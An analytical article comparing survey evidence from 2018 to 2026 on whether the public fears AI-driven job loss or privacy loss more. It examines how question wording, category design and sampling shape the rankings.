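Pew used different categories in the two surveys, so the table below adds some together to make the comparison fairer. These sums are upper limits, because one answer could count in two categories. The last two columns convert the shares into percentages of all adults.

| Main reason given | 2021, of those asked | 2025, of those asked | 2021, of all adults | 2025, of all adults |
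| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss | 19% | 9% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Privacy, as Pew coded it | 16% | 3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Privacy, hacking and misuse together | up to 24% | up to 14% | up to 8.9% | up to 8.0% |
| Loss of human abilities or connection, overreliance | up to 19% | 27% | up to 7.0% | 15.4% |
| AI too powerful or out of control | up to 10% | 17% | up to 3.7% | 9.7% |
| Mistakes and false information | 6% | 18% | 2.2% | 10.3% |

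In Pew's coding, the share citing privacy fell from 16% to 3%, but Pew counted hacking with privacy in 2021 and with misuse in 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) quotes a man in his 40s who feared that criminals would use AI to fake people's voices and steal their identities. The report gives this as an example of misuse, though a coder in 2021 could reasonably have put it under privacy. The share of all adults citing privacy, hacking or misuse hardly changed between the two years. It was larger than the share citing jobs in both years, though it includes propaganda and other misuse that has little to do with privacy.

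How answers are grouped also affects which worry ranks first. If Pew had combined human connection and overreliance in 2021, as it did in 2025, that group could have tied with jobs at 19%.

The two follow-up questions also went to different kinds of people. The 2021 question went only to people who were more concerned than excited, which ruled out anyone who was equally concerned and excited. The 2025 question went to people who rated the risks high, about a quarter of whom rated the benefits high too. People with less education were more likely to be asked in 2021, when 40% of Americans without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of those with one. They were less likely to be asked in 2025, when only 51% of people with no education beyond high school rated the risks high, compared with 60% or more of everyone else.

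In 2021, 36% of people with no more than a high school education were concerned about AI doing repetitive work tasks, compared with 12% of people with postgraduate degrees. The 2025 question therefore reached relatively fewer of the people most likely to worry about automation, which probably explains only a small part of the fall in mentions of job loss from 19% to 9%.

The question's wording also changed, from the use of AI "in daily life" to its risks "for society as a whole". Asking about daily life may make people think of their phones and who might be listening, while asking about society should prompt more answers about collective harms such as unemployment. That makes the drop in answers about jobs more surprising.

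Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. In the published order of the 2025 questions, Pew asked the open question after asking about telling AI-made pictures and text from human ones, people's control over AI in their own lives, and AI making people worse at doing things on their own. The three largest groups of answers covered much the same subjects. In 2021, the open question came straight after the one about excitement and concern, which named no particular harm.

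With so many differences, the fall in answers about jobs doesn't prove that Americans became less afraid of job loss. By June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* gives 52% for June 2026. With more people worried overall, the share naming jobs could have fallen because people had new worries in addition to the old one.

### Other open questions after the release

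The polling firm Civiqs used different questions and a different panel, and also found that several worries were more common than worry about jobs. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), it asked Americans between April and August 2025 in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. Software helped sort 4,565 answers into categories, and the firm's staff reviewed the results. Unlike Pew, Civiqs put each answer in only one category, based on the worry it expressed most strongly.

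False or mistaken output was the most common answer, at 21%, followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%) and dependence on AI (11%). Jobs and other economic effects had 9%, and privacy and data security had 7%, a gap that weighting and rounding could explain. Deepfakes and identity fraud were a separate category, at 8%, and adding them to privacy would put it well ahead of jobs.

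The word "unsafe" probably lowered the figure for jobs, because people can expect AI to put millions out of work without thinking of that as a safety problem. One respondent wrote that AI wasn't frightening but that "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". Others complained that AI was taking creative work and leaving people the mundane tasks. The privacy complaints had changed in a similar way. People objected to companies training AI on their old posts and photographs, as well as to being watched.

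Job loss ranked higher among teenagers. In September and October 2025, Pew asked American teenagers what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and asked the 354 who expected a negative effect for their main reason. Overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity was named by 34%, and job loss by 25% (Pew Research Center, 2026). *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, the California School Boards Association's summary, lists misinformation and misuse as the next most common concerns and doesn't mention privacy. Most of the teenagers will start work within those 20 years, so it makes sense that a larger share of them brought up jobs than of adults, whom Pew asked about risks without giving a time frame.

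Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry over job loss has shown up throughout Pew's research on AI. Open-ended answers also show that the worry is persistent, but it was not the top concern in Pew's 2025 surveys of adults and teenagers.

Outside the United States, free answers are harder to compare. In the British government's survey, for example, people can answer with only a single word. The widest collection comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. In December 2025 it invited Claude's users to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude also sorted the answers and could record several concerns for each person.

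In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). AIScroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* gives 13.1% for surveillance and privacy. The jobs category was broad and included inequality and stagnant wages. Even so, people could name more than one worry, which might have put privacy ahead of jobs if it were a common second worry, but privacy still ranked lower.

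These interviews can't represent the views of the general public, however large the sample. Everyone interviewed already used a chatbot, and people who are very worried about their privacy are unlikely to share their hopes and fears with an AI company's software. Regular users have also had more chances to notice chatbots making things up, which may be why unreliability ranked first among their concerns.

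Counting mentions may also understate how much jobs matter to the people who bring them up. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that concern about jobs and the economy predicted people's overall feelings about AI better than any other concern. It was also stronger in richer countries. Fear for jobs may turn people against AI, or people who already dislike AI may be more likely to mention jobs.

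## What people choose and rate when given a list of harms

People report concern about many more harms when a pollster names them than when they answer in their own words. Two large surveys from before ChatGPT's release used the same question for privacy and job loss, so they are the best evidence on whether privacy once ranked above job loss.

### Thirteen problems in June 2018

For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked 2,000 Americans to rate problems that AI might cause. YouGov ran the survey online from 6 to 14 June 2018. This was the same survey that showed people ten technologies and asked which ones used AI.

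Zhang and Dafoe described 13 problems, from biased hiring software to an arms race with China. Each person saw a random five of them and answered three questions about each:

1. How likely is it to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years?
2. How likely is it to affect large numbers of people around the world in that time?
3. How important is it for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important)?

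About 770 people rated each problem. Most earlier surveys had covered a single problem, such as autonomous weapons or face recognition. Zhang and Dafoe used the same wording for all 13 to make the answers comparable. The table shows the problems closest to privacy and work, and the full results are in *Appendix C* of the survey report.

| Problem | Importance (0 to 3) | Rank of 13 | Likelihood in the US | Rank of 13 |
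| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data privacy | 2.62 | 1 | 67% | 3 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.59 | 2 | 66% | 4 |
| Surveillance | 2.56 | 4 (tied) | 69% | 1 |
| Hiring bias | 2.54 | 7 | 60% | 10 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.53 | 8 (tied) | 69% | 2 |
| Technological unemployment | 2.50 | 12 | 62% | 5 |

Respondents rated privacy the most important problem, and technological unemployment came 12th. Only the failure of critical AI systems was rated lower, though Zhang and Dafoe described it as an accident that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. Presumably nobody thinks unemployment is worse than such an accident, and Zhang and Dafoe concluded that respondents gave lower importance ratings to dangers they thought improbable. Some of privacy's lead over jobs may therefore come from people thinking that a loss of privacy was more likely.

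Unemployment ranked higher on likelihood alone, in fifth place behind surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks. When Zhang and Dafoe multiplied likelihood by importance, surveillance came first, data privacy second and unemployment sixth.

The 13 importance scores differ little, all lying between 2.47 and 2.62 on a three-point scale, so people thought every problem on the list deserved careful management. Privacy's lead of 0.12 points over unemployment is probably genuine. With 770 ratings of each problem, chance would produce a gap above 0.11 less than 5% of the time, even if people had disagreed as much as the scale allows. That calculation ignores weighting, which makes the scores somewhat less precise, but real ratings also vary much less than the maximum.

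Scores varied more between groups of people than between problems. About 85% of Americans over 73 considered each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated all the problems lower. A survey with a larger share of older people would therefore show more concern about every problem, but the ranking of the problems might not change.

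The survey's timing may have raised concern about privacy. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the media were widely covering data privacy, surveillance, cyber attacks and digital manipulation at the time. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken less than three months earlier, and respondents trusted Facebook less than any other organisation on the list to develop AI. Without a similar survey from 2017, we cannot tell how much of privacy's lead was due to the scandal.

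Worrying about a harm is also different from wanting companies and governments to manage it. Someone who is very afraid of losing her job may think that retraining is up to her, or that no government can hold back technology. Even so, this survey is the best evidence for the first part of the common claim. Americans in 2018 rated privacy above jobs on both importance and likelihood.

### Eight countries in July 2019

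A year later, Kelley and colleagues asked people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria what AI would do to their country in the next ten years. Respondents saw pairs of opposite outcomes, such as less privacy or more privacy, one pair at a time and in random order. They could also answer "no change" or "don't know". The question went to all respondents who had heard of AI, about 9,660 people.

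Kelley and colleagues report that people feared job loss and loss of privacy almost equally. Of those surveyed, 53% expected AI to lead to job losses and 22% expected job gains, while 52% expected less privacy and 23% expected more. The third most common fear they report was weaker personal relationships, which 46% expected. Healthcare was the main hope, with 56% expecting it to improve.

Averages across eight countries hide large differences. The share expecting job losses ranged from 39% to 76%. The share expecting less privacy was between 50% and 64% everywhere except India, where it was 31%. So in at least one country, the share expecting job losses was at least 12 points higher than the share expecting less privacy.

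India supplied about 15% of the answers, enough to affect the overall result. Kelley and colleagues warn that members of Indian survey panels are especially likely to give the answers they think are wanted, so their optimism may be exaggerated. Without India, the share expecting less privacy rises to about 56%. The share expecting job losses is at most about 56%, because at least 39% of Indians expected them. In the other seven countries combined, the share expecting less privacy was therefore equal to or slightly higher than the share expecting job losses.

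The panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria also had a larger share of city dwellers than those countries do, and everyone answered online. Kelley and colleagues say their findings don't represent the general population, particularly in those three countries.

Some of the written answers from 2019 show the range of concerns that people called "privacy". An American suspected that their phone was listening to conversations, because they saw advertisements for things they had only talked about. A Nigerian complained about a popular app that "undresses people", more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Fake nude pictures are now a standard example of the harm done by generative AI.

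Privacy ranked ahead of job loss as a concern in a 2018 US survey, and the two roughly tied overall in a 2019 survey of eight countries. Most Americans in a Gallup survey from the same period expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but that question was only about jobs, so the answers don't show whether people feared job loss more than loss of privacy.

### How the design of a list picks the winner

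Which harm comes first can depend on how a pollster divides up the list and how many answers people may give. Suppose that, of 100 people, 42 worry most about privacy and next about jobs, 34 worry most about jobs and next about false information, and 24 worry most about false information and next about privacy. Privacy comes first if each person gives one answer, but jobs comes first if each gives two, with 76 mentions to 66 for privacy.

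One pollster lists privacy as a single item. Another splits it into data collection by companies, surveillance by governments and theft by hackers. People who care most about privacy use all their answers on privacy items, and everyone who chooses privacy spreads their answers evenly over the three items.

| How the pollster asks | Privacy | Jobs | False information | Ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
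| One answer, privacy as one item | 42 | 34 | 24 | Privacy |
| One answer, privacy as three items | 14 each | 34 | 24 | Jobs |
| Two answers, privacy as one item | 66 | 76 | 58 | Jobs |
| Two answers, privacy as three items | 36 each | 34 | 58 | False information |

When people can give only one answer, splitting privacy into separate options divides its supporters and puts jobs in the lead. When they can give two, the split also lowers the count for jobs, because the 42 people who care most about privacy choose two privacy options instead of choosing jobs second. A question that lets people choose three harms from a long list can work in the same way.

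Asking people to rate every item mostly avoids the problem, because a high score for surveillance doesn't lower the score for jobs. Splitting privacy into several items then tends to help it reach the top, since any one of them could come first. Four of Zhang and Dafoe's 13 problems were about data or online deception, while only unemployment and hiring bias were about work. The larger number of items doesn't explain their result, though, because unemployment scored below all four.

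People who are worried about AI tend to give every harm a high rating, so the differences between harms are small and hard to distinguish from noise.

In the surveys from after the release, harms missing from the list turn out to be a serious problem.

### After the release, 2023 to 2025

Americans were still pessimistic about privacy eight months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 53% thought AI was doing more to hurt than help people keep their personal information private, 10% thought it helped more, and 37% weren't sure. Pew surveyed 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023.

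Pew asked about eight uses of AI, and people were much more positive about some of them than about privacy. For example, 49% thought AI did more to help than hurt people trying to find products and services online, and 15% thought the opposite. People with degrees were more favourable than others about most of the uses, but not about privacy, where 59% of graduates thought AI did more harm, compared with half of everyone else. This fear doesn't seem to fade as people learn more about technology, although education is only a rough guide to what people know about AI.

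A majority of Americans (53%) saw AI as a threat to privacy well after their attention is commonly said to have moved to jobs. This figure can't show whether privacy was still ahead of jobs, because Pew's list was about whether AI helps people do particular things, such as look after their health or make safe cars, and included no matching figure for employment.

In Anthropic's late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, job loss led the listed harms at 64%, ahead of cognitive dependency (people coming to rely on AI to think for them) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. People could give more than one answer. Job loss gained by far the most from being listed. Its 64% was almost three times the share who raised jobs and the economy in Anthropic's open-ended interviews with Claude users, though the two groups were very different.

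The survey most like Zhang and Dafoe's came from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools about reasoning. Its researchers searched the internet for worries about AI and drew up a list of 16 (Travis M., *Study Report*). In October 2025 they recruited 403 people in the United States through Positly, their own recruitment platform. Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Half read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples.

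Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, the use of AI for authoritarian control third, and job loss fourth. The top three scored clearly higher than the bottom 12, but the margin of error for job loss overlapped with that of at least one of the top three, so third and fourth place could easily be reversed.

Privacy wasn't a separate item on the list, but parts of it appeared under other headings. The definition of authoritarian control began with "pervasive surveillance". The longer description of scams included a warning about marketing messages based on everything a company knows about a person. The example used for job loss also involved a kind of surveillance: it was Amazon Go, a shop without cashiers where AI tracks what customers pick up and charges them when they leave.

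The list had no item about companies collecting too much data, so the study doesn't show how privacy would have ranked. The researchers may have left it out because they came across fewer complaints about privacy in 2025 than they would have in 2018, or because they thought the other items covered it.

Surveillance is the closest match between this list and the one from 2018. It ranked ahead of unemployment on both importance and likelihood in 2018, and the item that included it ranked slightly ahead of job loss in 2025. The rank for jobs changed more, from 12th of 13 on importance to fourth of 16 on concern. But unemployment had ranked fifth on likelihood in 2018, and compared with that, its rank hardly changed. The samples also differ in quality, since YouGov matched its 2,000 respondents to the adult population, while Clearer Thinking surveyed a fifth as many people from a recruitment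 platform.

Travis M. also found strong evidence that people who feared for jobs because of AI tended to fear surveillance, scams and most other harms on the list. Every concern was positively correlated with every other, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that the public gives up one fear to take on another. A person can become more worried about jobs and privacy at the same time, and a ranking would show only which worry grew faster.

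### The polls of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, pollsters published several surveys on AI. Concern about jobs was high in the surveys that listed it, but the published results include very little about privacy.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view. AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about both.

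Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also report how adults rated four other goals. Most thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Privacy wasn't among the six goals, so protecting workers couldn't have ranked below it.

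Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job loss, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. They also interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who wanted the government to protect children, teenagers and privacy. AP-NORC's list includes job loss but not privacy, so the figures leave out that part of Stewart's answer.

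This question also has the same limitation as Zhang and Dafoe's, since it measures what people want the government to do. Protecting workers is popular for reasons unrelated to AI, so some of the eight in ten may have been expressing a general view of what governments are for.

Every year Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things, few of which concern AI. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fears of AI reached the top ten for the first time in 2026. AI "harming the political process" ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but within the top 25. Chapman collected the answers in the spring.

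David Brancaccio, Marketplace's correspondent, took this to mean that people worry about AI's effects on the whole system rather than about robots taking their jobs. But the list doesn't separate the two very well. Someone who expects mass unemployment has good reason to fear that AI will hurt the economy, and might see little difference between that item and being replaced at work. Chapman in effect split the fear about jobs into two items, as a pollster might split privacy into surveillance and hacking.

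On privacy at work, Marketplace reports that people in the survey were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees. But this result compares hopes and fears about new technology, and Marketplace gives no ranking that would allow a comparison with job loss.

AI seems to have moved from the bottom of general lists of dangers in 2018 to near the top in Chapman's list. In another part of their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe had people judge 15 global risks, including wars, epidemics and food crises. Respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance on average, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Only a failure to address climate change got a lower score for impact. Chapman's list was different, and its items named specific harms, which people may find easier to fear than "harmful consequences".

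Other pollsters focused on larger dangers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered the risks of AI as a whole, so respondents could have been thinking of jobs, privacy or extinction.

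Quinnipiac introduced its results with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Pollsters ask about what is in the news, which also influences how people answer. In June 2018 the news was full of stories about Facebook and personal data. Ortutay and Sanders note that by September 2026 the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some of the apparent change in public worries between those years is a change in what pollsters chose to ask about.

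### Job loss in general and losing one's own job

Headlines about fear of job loss usually rely on questions about society as a whole. In April 2023, for example, a Forbes Advisor poll found that 77% of respondents were concerned that AI would cause job loss within a year. The question covered job loss of any size, so the result doesn't show how many jobs people expected to disappear or whether they expected to lose their own.

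Workers are much less worried when asked about their own jobs. In a YouGov poll, 28% of people with full-time or part-time jobs were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of advances in AI, while 62% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. In another YouGov poll, for The Economist, 63% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs available, according to TechRadar.

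Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern. According to its headline, Americans expect AI to cause job losses, but workers don't think their own jobs will disappear. Dreksler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their review of surveys in North America and Europe. Most people there didn't expect AI to replace them in the next few years, but they thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it.

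YouGov suggests that workers may be calm about their own jobs because few of them have seen anyone lose work to AI. Only 13% of Americans knew someone who had. People may also know their own jobs better than other people's. A nurse can list a dozen things she does that a computer can't, but may know of only one or two things that an accountant does. Either explanation could account for people being more confident about their own jobs than about everyone else's, but only the first predicts that their confidence will fall as layoffs spread.

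In the YouGov poll, 38% of workers under 30 were concerned about losing their job or hours, compared with 25% of older workers. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were also more likely than older Americans to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on. But they were also more likely to think that AI would create economic gains for everyone.

The time limit in a question may have little effect on people's answers. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether AI would create or destroy jobs, and randomly assigned them a period of 10, 20 or 50 years or no period at all. The answers barely differed between groups, and about a quarter of each group said they didn't know. The 77% in the Forbes Advisor poll may therefore have been expressing general unease about AI and jobs more than a prediction for the next 12 months.

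The gap between societal and personal worry extends beyond jobs to AI's effects in general. Clearer Thinking asked participants about these effects before showing them the list, and 55% reported a high level of concern for society, compared with 35% for their own lives. When each person's two answers were compared, 43% were more concerned about society and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

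Privacy might be an exception, since nearly everyone has personal data to lose. None of these surveys tests this directly, since their questions about privacy are about the country or people in general. Zhang and Dafoe's survey comes closest. In it, Americans thought that 11 of the 13 problems were more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. For the other two, data privacy and driverless cars, the difference was too small to rule out chance. But the difference for privacy, 1.7 percentage points, was close to the 2.3 points for unemployment, so Americans didn't see the threat to privacy as much closer to home than the threat to jobs.

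## The British government's survey, where privacy and jobs are asked about separately

The British government has surveyed the public about both fears since 2021, but it asks about privacy mainly in questions on data, and about jobs in questions on AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) reported the first results. The centre, a government unit for the responsible use of data and AI, later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

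The polling company Savanta has run the survey four times, questioning between 4,200 and 5,000 adults online each time. Two waves came before the release of ChatGPT, in late 2021 and in June and July 2022, and two came after, in August 2023 and in July and August 2024. Savanta filled quotas for age, region and other characteristics instead of drawing people at random, so the samples have the usual weaknesses of online panels. In each wave, it also telephoned about 200 people with few digital skills.

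### The risks of data and the risks of AI

In the first two waves, Savanta asked people to choose the single greatest risk of data use in society. The most common answer was that organisations would not hold data securely, or that someone would hack or steal it. It was the choice of 25% of respondents in 2021 and 28% in 2022, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022). The sale of data for profit came second, rising from 18% to 24%.

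From 2023 people could pick more than one risk. In the third report, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, 57% picked insecure or stolen data and 55% picked the sale of data. A year later, in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the figures were 57% and 54%, while 33% picked surveillance and 32% picked a lack of choice over when organisations share their data.

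The rise from 28% to 57% is almost no evidence of a change in opinion, because respondents could give more answers. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit nevertheless linked a rise in concern about data breaches in 2023 to news of a leak from the police in Northern Ireland. If it was referring to this question, the effect of the news can't be separated from the effect of the new format. The following year provides a better test of the effect of news, because the format seems to have stayed the same. Among people who had noticed news about data, the share who recalled a story about a breach or leak fell from 36% to 17%, but concern about insecure data stayed at 57%.

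In August 2023 Savanta also asked people to choose up to three of the greatest risks of AI. Job displacement came first with 45%, followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Cyber-crime and terrorism had 23%, as did decisions that people can't understand or explain, and biased AI had 14%. Among people without degrees, 48% chose job displacement, compared with 41% of graduates.

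Privacy could hardly have come first in 2023, because it wasn't among the options. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit says it added "AI will collect and use personal data without consent" for the 2024 wave. Some people who were worried about their data may have chosen cyber-crime in 2023, but someone who disliked a company keeping her conversations with a chatbot had no obvious answer to choose. The unit's report on the 2024 wave gives no results for the longer list, so it doesn't show whether privacy would have ranked above jobs.

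The 57% for insecure data and the 45% for jobs don't show that privacy was the greater fear, because they come from separate questions, one about data and one about AI. The risks the government reported from the data question were mostly about who gets hold of information, and none was about unemployment. Respondents couldn't express a fear of being replaced by software at work in their answers about data, and they had trouble expressing a worry about their medical records in their answers about AI.

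Security remained the top concern about data in 2023, though the summaries of the 2022 and 2023 reports could easily give the impression of a shift from data security and privacy to jobs. In 2022, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation headed one finding about data "Data security and privacy are the top concerns". In 2023, after ChatGPT's release and with more questions about AI in the survey, its summary highlighted widespread concern that AI would displace jobs. The same summary also included the finding about data security.

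### The choice experiment

The survey of August 2023 included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between scenarios whose features vary. This can reveal what matters to people without asking them to rank their worries. It worked as follows:

1. Savanta showed each person five pairs of scenarios in which someone would use AI, and asked which of each pair they preferred.
2. Every scenario combined one of six uses, one of four benefits and one of six risks, which makes 144 possible combinations. For example, AI might look for cancer in an x-ray, do it faster than other methods, and carry a risk that someone could steal people's personal information.
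3. Half of the respondents saw the risk alone. The other half saw the risk together with a safeguard, meaning a step that would be taken to deal with it.
4. From all these choices, a statistical model estimated how often people would pick a scenario with each feature. A score of 50% means that the feature made no difference.

| Risk in the scenario | Score when people saw the risk alone | Score when people saw the risk with a safeguard |
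| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone could steal personal information | 38.2% | 46.2% |
| The technology is biased against some groups | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| It is hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Decisions are hard to challenge | 52.3% | 51.4% |
| It is hard to understand how the technology decides | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| People won't know whether AI is in use | 59.8% | 53.0% |

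Theft of personal information put people off the most, by a clear margin. A promise to keep the information secure removed most of this effect. Among people who saw safeguards, bias had the lowest score.

The scores are relative because every scenario in the first version carried some risk, so people who avoided theft and bias had to accept a different risk. The 59.8% at the bottom of the table therefore doesn't mean that people like organisations to use AI in secret.

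Job loss was not among the six risks, so the experiment can't show whether people would rather risk their data or their jobs. Theft's low score is evidence only that it matters more than the five other risks, most of which are about how an organisation runs its system. The order might have been different if the centre had included a risk such as "some staff may lose their jobs".

What AI was used for affected people's decisions far more than the risk did. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation attributes 60.9% of the decisions to the use, 24.1% to the risk and 14.9% to the benefit. Scenarios in which AI looked for cancer scored 76.7%, compared with 33.2% for marking homework and 32.8% for judging whether someone would fail to repay a loan. Reading x-rays is part of a doctor's job and marking homework is part of a teacher's, so people don't seem to have chosen mainly by whose work AI would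 take over. The scenarios didn't mention staff, so people may not have thought about this at all.

The experiments in the other three waves were about data sharing, and they show how much privacy concern depends on who receives the data. In 2021, people chose scenarios involving the National Health Service 69% of the time and those involving social media companies 36% of the time. The 2022 experiment named no organisations, and people's choices depended most on whether the data could identify people. In 2024, the organisations sharing and receiving the data accounted for over 70% of people's choices.

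The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit concluded from the 2024 experiment that people care less about whether data is anonymous than about who collects or uses it, but the experiment's design doesn't support this. Half the sample saw only anonymised data and the other half only identifiable data, and everyone had to choose one scenario from each pair. Participants who objected to identifiable data couldn't reject it, because both of their options involved it. The experiment could show only whether identifiability changed people's preferences between organisations, which it did for schools.

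### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Among people who had heard of AI, pessimism about its effect on society grew between mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. The share who scored that effect from 0 to 3, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), rose from 20% to 25%. With about 3,900 answers each time, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two percentage points.

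The figure for 2024 was 33%, eight points higher than the year before, but the government had redefined a negative answer as a score of 0–4. It also widened the positive band from 8–10 to 6–10, and the share of positive answers rose from 14% to 43%. Because the definitions changed, neither increase measures how much opinion shifted that year.

The largest change was among the people with few digital skills whom Savanta interviewed by phone. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Each figure is based on fewer than 200 people, and the jump is so large that something about the interviews may also have changed. If the rise was real, news coverage is a more likely cause than experience of ChatGPT, since these people mostly avoid even online banking.

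People also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on healthcare, as they had about work. The share expecting it to be good fell from 57% to 51% over the same period.

Awareness of AI rose from 89% in 2022 to 95% in 2023 and 96% in 2024. The share who said they could explain AI at least partly was 63% in late 2021, fell to 56% in 2022, then rose to 66% in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The seven-point fall happened over about six months, before ChatGPT's release, for no obvious reason. Some of the later rise could therefore be a return to the earlier level, and a change of a few points between any two waves is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect.

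Savanta also asked people who had heard of AI for one word that best represented how they felt about it. The government published counts for the commonest words, and dividing them by the number of valid answers gives these shares:

| Word | Mid-2022 | August 2023 | Mid-2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scary | 9.3% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Worry or worried | 5.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Robot | 7.3% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

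"Scary" was already the most common word before ChatGPT's release. Its share grew by about half in two years, while the share for "robot" fell by more than half. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit suggests that people had come to know chatbots and moved from a sensational picture of AI to a more realistic one. This picture evidently frightened more of them. The one-word answers don't show what people were afraid of. A translator who is losing clients and someone who has just read about killer machines could both answer "scary".

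The survey provides less evidence of how fear for jobs changed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's summary of the 2022 wave said that views on AI and job opportunities were split, and that AI was not yet at the front of people's minds. In August 2023, 43% expected AI to harm job opportunities for people like them, and 22% expected it to help. In 2024, 40% expected harm to job opportunities for themselves and their families. Opinion may well have turned against AI on jobs around the time of ChatGPT's release, but there is no sign that it continued to worsen the following year, even though the share of people using chatbots at least monthly in their personal lives rose from 34% to 40%.

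People who didn't use chatbots for work were more worried about jobs. In 2024, 48% of them expected AI to harm job opportunities, compared with 40% of everyone surveyed. Using a chatbot may reassure people, or confident people may be more likely to try one. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people came to fear for their jobs because they saw for themselves what ChatGPT could do.

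In 2024 the government also added an item on the trustworthiness of news and information online, and 44% of respondents expected AI to harm it, a larger share than for jobs. As with privacy, many people turned out to be worried about a harm that the 2023 questions had left out.

### What people were posting at the time

Alongside the 2024 survey, government researchers studied posts on X, formerly Twitter. They collected 3,539 posts about data or AI made since January by 59 British news accounts, and 9,121 posts about AI made by users in general over two months that summer. A researcher sorted all the news posts, and a random third of the others, into themes.

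Jobs and privacy were themes in both sets. News accounts often posted a study's headline estimate of how many jobs AI might replace, and less often posted reassuring stories, such as companies expecting to recruit more staff. Other users also worried about being replaced, though some argued that AI would improve jobs or create them. Posts about job losses tended to rely on anecdotes, while the more hopeful ones often cited research. The risks users mentioned included surveillance, false information and cyber-attacks on businesses.

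The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit didn't publish how many posts fell under each theme, and the numbers would be hard to interpret because they would partly reflect the search terms. To enter the general collection, a post had to mention AI together with a word from a list that the researchers had based on the survey, including words about jobs, healthcare and education. The study can illustrate how people talked about jobs in mid-2024, but it can't show whether they talked about jobs more than about privacy.

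### Both harms on one list

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) put privacy and jobs on the same list in its first Public Engagement Survey. It wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses and used answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over, collected between November 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 21% of the adults at those addresses took part. The sample is much stronger than the tracker's, and people without internet access could answer on paper.

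The most common concern was that information from AI might be inaccurate (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%), the spread of false or misleading information (64%), and job loss (63%). Deliberately misleading images or videos concerned 62%, and damage to people's ability to think creatively or critically concerned 57%. Only 3% had no concerns.

With so many respondents, the six-point gap between privacy and jobs is far too large to be due to chance. But "privacy and security" covers both objections to companies collecting personal data and fear of hackers. The percentages for these six harms alone add up to 389%, so the average respondent chose nearly four of them. The question therefore measures how many people share each worry, but not which one matters most to them.

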